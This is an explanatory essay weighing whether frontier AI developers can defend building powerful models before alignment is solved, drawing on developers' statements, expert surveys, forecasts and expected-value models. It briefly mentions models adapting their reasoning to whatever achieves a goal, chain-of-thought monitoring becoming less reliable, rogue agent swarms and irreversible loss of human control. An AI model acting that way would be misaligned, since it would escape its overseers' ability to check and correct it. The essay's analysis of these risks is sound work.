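# Building powerful AI before its safety is understood: whether the bet can be defended

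## What the bet is and what the choices are

A few companies train the most capable AI models, which is called frontier AI development. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Their leaders expect large benefits, such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth. Several of them also warn that the technology could lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. The companies keep building these systems although research on how to make them safe is unfinished, and Anthropic has described its choice to do so as a bet.

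### What developers can and cannot do

A frontier developer uses a great deal of computing power to train a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. In pretraining, software adjusts these values step by step until the network predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The company then tests the model and decides whether to sell access to it. It also uses the model to help build the next one. If AI systems developed their more capable successors with little or no human involvement, that would be recursive self-improvement.

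Developers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. This creates the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Pachocki divides the problem into two parts. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to accomplish the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar.

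Value alignment is the harder of the two because it depends on generalization, which means applying what a model learned in training to situations that training never covered. Developers have two main methods. They can reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training included. Or they can choose training data that give the model a well-behaved character to imitate. Pachocki warns that heavy further training on very hard objectives can undo the effect of this second method, because the model may learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to whatever achieves the goal.

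"Safety is not understood" means that developers have no accepted method for showing in advance that a more capable model will behave as intended. They can test a finished model and often correct the faults they find. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization and probably will not get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He adds that OpenAI's main check, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, is becoming less reliable.

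Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent, but companies have already begun to write them. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company now prepares one before certain training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly. Writing a safety case adds discipline, but it doesn't settle what evidence would be good enough.

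### The bet as a decision

There are four broad options. Full speed means developing AI at the pace competition sets, with no delay for safety. Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. A pause means stopping the training of more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The last option is never to build such models.

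These choices overlap more than their names suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman has made the same distinction. But one of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors, which would stop that one use of the model. The 2023 open letter asked for an outright pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts. A pause that ends only when researchers have proved a model safe could become permanent if no such proof is possible.

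In its simplest form, the decision leads either to catastrophe or to a future with advanced AI and no catastrophe. This leaves out dangers that are not catastrophes in the sense used here but still matter to the choice of option. Amodei worries that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be terrible but recoverable. Altman fears that one person, company or country could use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, which would leave humans in control, though only a few of them.

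A winter drive can illustrate the terms used to reason about such decisions. Suppose a family has to drive home over a mountain pass and can leave tonight or tomorrow morning. The driver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that snow has closed the pass. That figure is her credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. If the pass is closed, the family will have to turn back and lose six hours. Waiting until morning would lose them two hours for certain. To find the expected value of an option, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Leaving tonight has an expected loss of 0.1 × 6, or 0.6 hours, which is less than two, so she should go. She should wait only if her credence that the pass is closed rises above one in three.

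Her 10 per cent might come from twenty winters of road records or from a glance at the sky. The expected loss is 0.6 hours either way. But if she only glanced at the sky, one call to the road authority could move her estimate to 2 per cent or to 60. When new evidence could easily move her credence like this, she has low confidence in it, however high or low the credence is. Low confidence is a good reason to call before she starts the car, but not a reason to stay where she is.

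The same arithmetic applies to AI, with some awkward differences. No telephone call will settle the matter, and the worst loss is permanent. For any option *a*, let *p*(*a*) be the credence in catastrophe if that option is taken. Then:

expected value of *a* = *p*(*a*) × (value of catastrophe) + (1 − *p*(*a*)) × (value of the future that *a* leads to without catastrophe)

Both the chance of catastrophe and the value of the good future can depend on which option is chosen. Pacing may make catastrophe less likely, but it may also delay the benefits, which would then come too late for people who die in the meantime. A single estimate of the risk from AI is therefore not enough to choose between the options. If someone put the risk at 10 per cent under full speed and 8 per cent under pacing (invented numbers), the case for pacing would rest on that two-point reduction, weighed against the harm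 of delay.

Amodei (2026) makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology and how societies govern it. This is right, and it is the reason for writing *p*(*a*) rather than *p*, but it does not establish that any option now open to a developer makes the risk small. "Never" is not a safe baseline either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that humanity faces threats to its survival other than AI.

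### The bet in the developers' words

Anthropic trains its models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants them to have. In it, the company acknowledges that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet on our part". Its reasoning is that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The company does not claim to have solved alignment. It warns that any given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values, and it wants people to be able to find and correct such faults before they spread.

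The argument depends mostly on what "regardless" means. It could mean that somebody will build powerful AI sooner or later, or that somebody will build it at about the same time and in about the same way whatever Anthropic does. The first claim is easy to accept, but a decision about speed needs something closer to the second, and Anthropic's own success gives some reason to doubt that one. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

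The bet also assumes that a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls this a race to the top. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is his own account. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Anthropic's example also draws rivals into racing towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low to make this a good trade.

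OpenAI's nearest equivalent, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), starts from the benefits. It argued that because the upside of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems generally smarter than humans) is so great, stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable. OpenAI also promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". It planned to release successively stronger systems and learn from each, so that society would seldom face a problem it had only one chance to get right. Its argument is only against stopping permanently, which leaves open how fast to proceed and whether to pause. OpenAI expected that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

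An older statement, OpenAI's Charter, comes closer to Anthropic's reasoning. In it, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence what happens, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also makes the unusual promise that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. More recently, Pachocki has said that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems and counter dangerous AI built by others.

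These justifications can fail separately. A reader who doubts that rivals would build powerful AI anyway can't rely on Anthropic's reason, but may still accept the appeal to benefits. A reader who thinks the benefits can wait twenty years may still be persuaded by the need for defence.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement about the bet comes from people answering different questions. The collective question is what humanity should do if it could act as one. The single-developer question is what one company should do when its rivals will make their own choices. The permission question is whether anyone may impose this risk on people who have not agreed to it.

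The collective and single-developer questions can have opposite answers, even from the same person. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also writes that he does not think greatly accelerating this kind of research is the right collective action, especially in the short term. These views are consistent, but they mean that OpenAI's conduct is not evidence of what he thinks the world should do.

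Amodei's position is harder to classify. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. If authoritarian states paused too, the worry about them would lose most of its force, but the appeal to benefits would not. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

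Neither answer settles the permission question. Even if building advanced AI raised the expected welfare of the average person, a company would still be choosing the gamble for billions of others, many of whom would refuse it. Bostrom likens the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but a surgeon who is right about the odds still needs the patient's consent. OpenAI seemed to accept something like this in 2023, when it called for "public consultation for major decisions", but consultation is weaker than consent, and the company did not propose to wait for either.

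Regulation is one way to shift the decision from companies to the public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that governments should be able to block the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests, much as aviation authorities can with aircraft. He accepts that the strongest systems may later need stricter treatment, closer to how nuclear materials are handled. Blocking release alone would be too late if a model is dangerous while still inside the company, and by November Amodei wanted governments to be able to block training and internal use too.

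### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend prohibition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom's summary, they regard disaster as almost certain and want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so even their position is nearer to an indefinite pause than to "never".

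In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Supporters of pacing want AI development to continue, but only as fast as safety work can keep up. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

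Building in order to steer, the position behind Anthropic's bet and OpenAI's Charter, means taking part in the race to influence how it goes. It is easy to combine with pacing, since it concerns who builds at the frontier, while pacing concerns how fast they build. The two conflict when slowing down would make a company lose the lead that gives it influence.

Others would build powerful AI quickly for its benefits. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the chance of much longer and better lives. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. US President Donald Trump comes closer to defending full speed throughout, because of national rivalry. Business Today reports that he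 rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins".

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this framing. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects spread over decades as people and institutions adapted. They expect people to keep control of AI by ordinary means, such as security engineering, audits and regulation, and they would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than drastically limit development. If they are right, the choice between full speed and a pause matters much less than the other positions imply, because there will be time to notice and correct mistakes.

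## Surveys and forecasts of catastrophe

Assessing the bet requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and estimates vary widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly 70 per cent from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. A worked example in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a figure of 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project.

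These people are answering different questions. Irving gave no time limit. Williams's figure covers three years and assumes that neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown happens. The AI Futures Project's figure is for an irreversible loss of human control during the last, fastest stage of development, if development proceeds at full speed. The people who speak up also don't represent their colleagues, since someone with an alarming view has more reason to announce it. A survey reduces both problems by putting the same question to a defined group.

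### What AI researchers answer

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, with answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The survey asked some of them how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the meaning of catastrophe used here. The 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of them ranged from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

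The mean is three times the median, so the choice between them matters for any calculation of expected value. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and it stays the same whether the most worried respondent says 30 per cent or 100. The mean is the probability someone would assign if they thought each respondent equally likely to be right, so a worried minority raises it. The survey gives no basis for choosing between the two.

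Small changes in wording shifted the 2023 answers slightly. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the risk above 10 per cent. When the question covered only the next hundred years, the typical answer was still 5 per cent. Either most respondents thought any catastrophe would come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

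Larger changes of wording had much larger effects. In a separate test, the general public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another. One version asked for percentages and the other for odds, and they showed different example probabilities. Wording probably affects specialists less, but it may still affect them. When a different research team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk. That doesn't contradict AI Impacts' figures, because a person can think a disaster 10 per cent likely and still worry more from day to day about misinformation or lost jobs.

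AI Impacts published its most recent round in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same general question, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

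Researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe doubled in a year, but the mean barely changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift among those in the middle can move the median straight from 5 to 10 percent. The answers also predate the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

The low response rate is a more serious weakness. The 51 per cent amounts to about 760 of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question, or 4 per cent of everyone the team invited. If all the researchers who did not reply put the risk below 10 per cent, the headline finding would describe a small minority. That is very unlikely, but the direction of the bias is hard to establish. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the 2023 survey as alarmist, and worried people may be more likely to complete a survey about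 catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to a different possible bias, towards researchers who are optimistic about how far the field can go. AI Impacts checked the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. Its team thinks the 2024 sample contains too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at the venues from which the sample was drawn.

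A Harvard audience shows how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject answered nearly the same question. Before the talk, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. The organisers had added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", so selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

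### Forecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruits superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on geopolitical questions, and compares their forecasts with those of specialists. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced its first large tournament of this kind, which ran from June to October 2022. By the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For the broader event of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

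*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so much. The institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading and arguing, and the worried group 31, but neither side moved much towards the other.

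They also looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. The answer to one of the best they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The two groups were closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come and how bad it would be. If a developer waits a few years for the experts to agree, they may still disagree.

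Since 2025 the institute has run a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and about 60 superforecasters, alongside a sample of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in experts' forecasts.

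Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, directly caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' answers on the assumption of slow or rapid progress up to 2030. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the answers without that assumption.

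| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption about progress | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Superforecasters' estimate for 2100 has hardly changed since the 2022 tournament, despite the release of ChatGPT and the AI developments that followed. Their estimate for 2030 is about ten times higher, even though half the time until then has passed. This comparison is rough because the two groups have different members. Comparing the experts' estimates would be rougher still, because the new panel includes many who do not specialise in AI.

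The event in the table also differs somewhat from the catastrophe that AI Impacts asked about. It includes a war or epidemic that AI caused and that killed a billion people, even though humanity could recover, but it excludes a permanent loss of control to AI systems in which nobody died. The panel's 5 per cent and the researchers' 10 per cent are therefore estimates of different events.

A broader definition of catastrophe can also make the estimates much higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. A financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050.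 The median expert put it at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent.

The table's rows for slow and rapid progress are the most useful for a decision about speed. Experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Even forecasters who disagreed about the size of the danger agreed that rapid progress is riskier partly because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt.

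The difference between 2 and 10 per cent is not an estimate of what pacing would achieve, because the scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030 as well as in how fast it got there. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Pacing would lead to the same capabilities later. Some of the difference must come from the capabilities themselves, and the forecasts do not show how much.

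### How far to trust the numbers

We can judge how far to trust forecasters by scoring their past predictions against what happened. A common score is the average, over many questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 10 per cent chance, about ten of them should occur. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe this way, because there is no set of comparable cases and a catastrophe might leave no survivors to score the forecasts.

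Surviving the century would also be weak evidence that the risk had been low. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe this century is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. The probability of a century without catastrophe is 0.99 if the lower figure is right and 0.90 if the higher one is, so surviving would shift the odds towards the lower figure by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. At that rate, it would take about 24 centuries without catastrophe to reach odds of ten to one.

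Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against results, and the panel has often predicted slower progress than occurred. In April and May 2026, its members predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

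In a panel survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best model of 2026 to solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that results had again outpaced most forecasters' expectations.

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have moved their forecasts much earlier. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2024 the date was 2042. But when asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098, 56 years later for what sounds like nearly the same achievement. The researchers could not fully explain this gap, which gives some reason to doubt that respondents have a settled view that any one question could bring out.

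Forecasters have erred in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in another survey were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

If people underestimate how fast AI improves, they may underestimate the danger too, and the panel's answers suggest roughly how much. Experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5 per cent in general and at 10 per cent if progress is rapid. A reader who is convinced that progress will be rapid has reason to start nearer the second figure. Doubling the estimate doesn't bring the sceptics' numbers up to those of Williams or the AI Futures Project, because a person can expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that it would kill or overpower everyone.

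A better record on short-term questions doesn't settle who is right about the long-term one. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were resolved fairly soon, where assuming that little will change is often right. That assumption could mislead them about a technology with no precedent, but it could also protect them from persuasive stories that never come true. Specialists may have entered the field because they already believed such a story. Short-term questions rarely show which is happening. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that, in the survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Their views of the next decade differed greatly, but their predictions for the next twelve months were too similar for the results to favour either group.

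One of the panel's questions asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. The institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of those descriptions, but changed its text after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objected that the two are different. The questions about catastrophe asked for probabilities directly, so this fault does not affect them.

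Another limitation of these forecasts is that they depend on how forecasters expect people to respond to the risk. The median expert on the panel gives even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster may put catastrophe at 2 per cent partly because they expect governments to step in, so that estimate would not show that government action is unnecessary.

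### Who wants to slow down

Researchers who see a substantial risk of catastrophe from AI do not necessarily want it developed more slowly. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, half of the researchers put that risk at 10 per cent or more, but 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29 per cent preferred the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

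Opinion may have shifted since. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech.ro) reports that the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and that almost 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop included in the figure. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the Cybernews survey took place a few weeks after Hubinger's warning and others had been widely reported.

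Among the American public, support for slowing looks stronger. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American group, in which 83 per cent favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. This figure combines two policies, and a person can want safety rules without wanting slower development. In the same poll, 65 per cent wanted American companies to pace development even if China did not agree to do likewise. The second result is more informative, but NDTV gives neither the sample size nor the full wording of the questions.

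*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public on its panel for a probability, they gave only a 35 per cent chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The respondents were different, and YouGov set no deadline. Even so, it is hard to believe that most Americans think extinction more likely than not when a similar public doubts that a far smaller disaster will happen. People who answered "somewhat likely" were probably expressing unease about AI more than estimating a probability.

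Polls of general attitudes are no more consistent. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to affect the country positively over twenty years, compared with 42 per cent of the public on the institute's panel in 2026. The institute draws many of its public forecasters from engaged participants in earlier research. It weights their answers to match the population, but they may still differ from everyone else.

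### What the answers can establish

Surveys are good evidence of how widely AI researchers' opinions differ. In the December 2024 answers, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. About three quarters gave at least 1 per cent. Concern about catastrophe is therefore not limited to a few eccentrics, though the field as a whole doesn't expect it. This is true of the people who replied, and probably of many who didn't.

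We cannot learn the true probability from these surveys, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not help. In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much closer agreement than among the researchers. But the models' training text includes the published polls, and Kauk thinks they are probably echoing it. Human experts also read one another's numbers, so a figure such as 10 per cent can become familiar without becoming better supported. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in September 2026. He also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Whether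 such numbers should guide policy at all is a separate question, but anyone who uses 10 per cent in a calculation should also try 1 and 25 per cent to see whether the decision changes.

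## Expected-value models: how much risk the benefits could justify

Whether a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is too high depends on what the world would get in return. Philosophers and economists have built simple models to find the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe below which building advanced AI has a higher expected value than not building it. Their estimates of this limit range from far below 1 per cent to near certainty. The range comes from differences in how the models value wealth, longer lives and people not yet born. It does not come from disagreement about how dangerous AI is, because the calculations do not use surveys of researchers.

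### Launching now or never

Bostrom objects to comparisons between Russian roulette and building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home healthy. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up over the months. A bypass operation concentrates the danger in a few hours and offers many healthier years to those who survive it.

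His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He judges them only by the interests of existing people, which is called the person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse. The impersonal view also counts people who will exist only if a certain choice is made, such as the generations that could follow if humanity survives.

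Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent. Someone who faced that risk every year could expect to live for 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

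(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to reverse. The condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to one third. The general formula is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

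Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful one. A constant yearly risk *m* gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ *m*, so the first example has *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Similarly, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life afterwards were twice as good, *q*₁ would be twice *q*₀, and the limit in the 60-year example would rise from one third to two thirds.

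Bostrom later adds two complications. One is discounting, which makes a year of life count for less the further off it is. His middle rate is 3 per cent a year. The other is diminishing returns, which make each further year add less to the value of a life than the one before. He points out that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although their life expectancy would be the same either way. Using a typical figure from health economics, he in effect makes a life of *L* years worth *L* to the power 0.74. Applying each change separately to the choice between now and never gives these limits:

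| Highest risk at which launching beats never launching | 1,400 years after launch | 60 years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Extra years add less and less | 93% | 26% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15% |

Discounting makes by far the largest difference. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth 33 undiscounted years and an expected 40 years are worth 18, so the gain falls from thirty-five-fold to less than twofold. Whether to discount at all is as much a moral question as a factual one. Many people care less about their distant future, but it is hard to say why a happy year should be worth less to someone merely because it comes later.

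Without discounting, the limit stays high even for a reader who thinks 1,400-year lives are unlikely, because the model still gives them enormous weight. Suppose a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of bringing such lives and otherwise left life expectancy at 40. The average would be 176 years, and the limit would be 77 per cent. With discounting at 3 per cent, the limit would be 7 per cent.

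The model compares launching superintelligence only with giving it up forever, so none of these limits shows that a developer may take a 40 per cent risk. If ten years of safety work could cut the risk from 40 to 10 per cent, launching today would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about life expectancy. In Bostrom's later models, which allow for waiting, a modest delay is often best. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

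### When extra wealth adds little

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, considers the benefits of economic growth instead of longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, he imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption, the goods and services people enjoy, by 10 per cent, about five times the usual American growth rate. It also carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the results are useful mainly for showing how the answer changes with the assumptions.

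To weigh growth against death, he needs to value life in terms of consumption. A common American estimate values a 40-year-old's remaining life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year, which is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of losing something worth six times annual consumption. The expected loss is 6 per cent of annual consumption, which is less than the gain, so society should go ahead. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 12 per cent, and society should never start.

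As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable to them relative to further consumption. With a 1 per cent yearly risk, society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, which can therefore rise without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare has a ceiling. Unlimited wealth would then score 7 on a scale where death scores 0 and life at today's American level of consumption scores 6.

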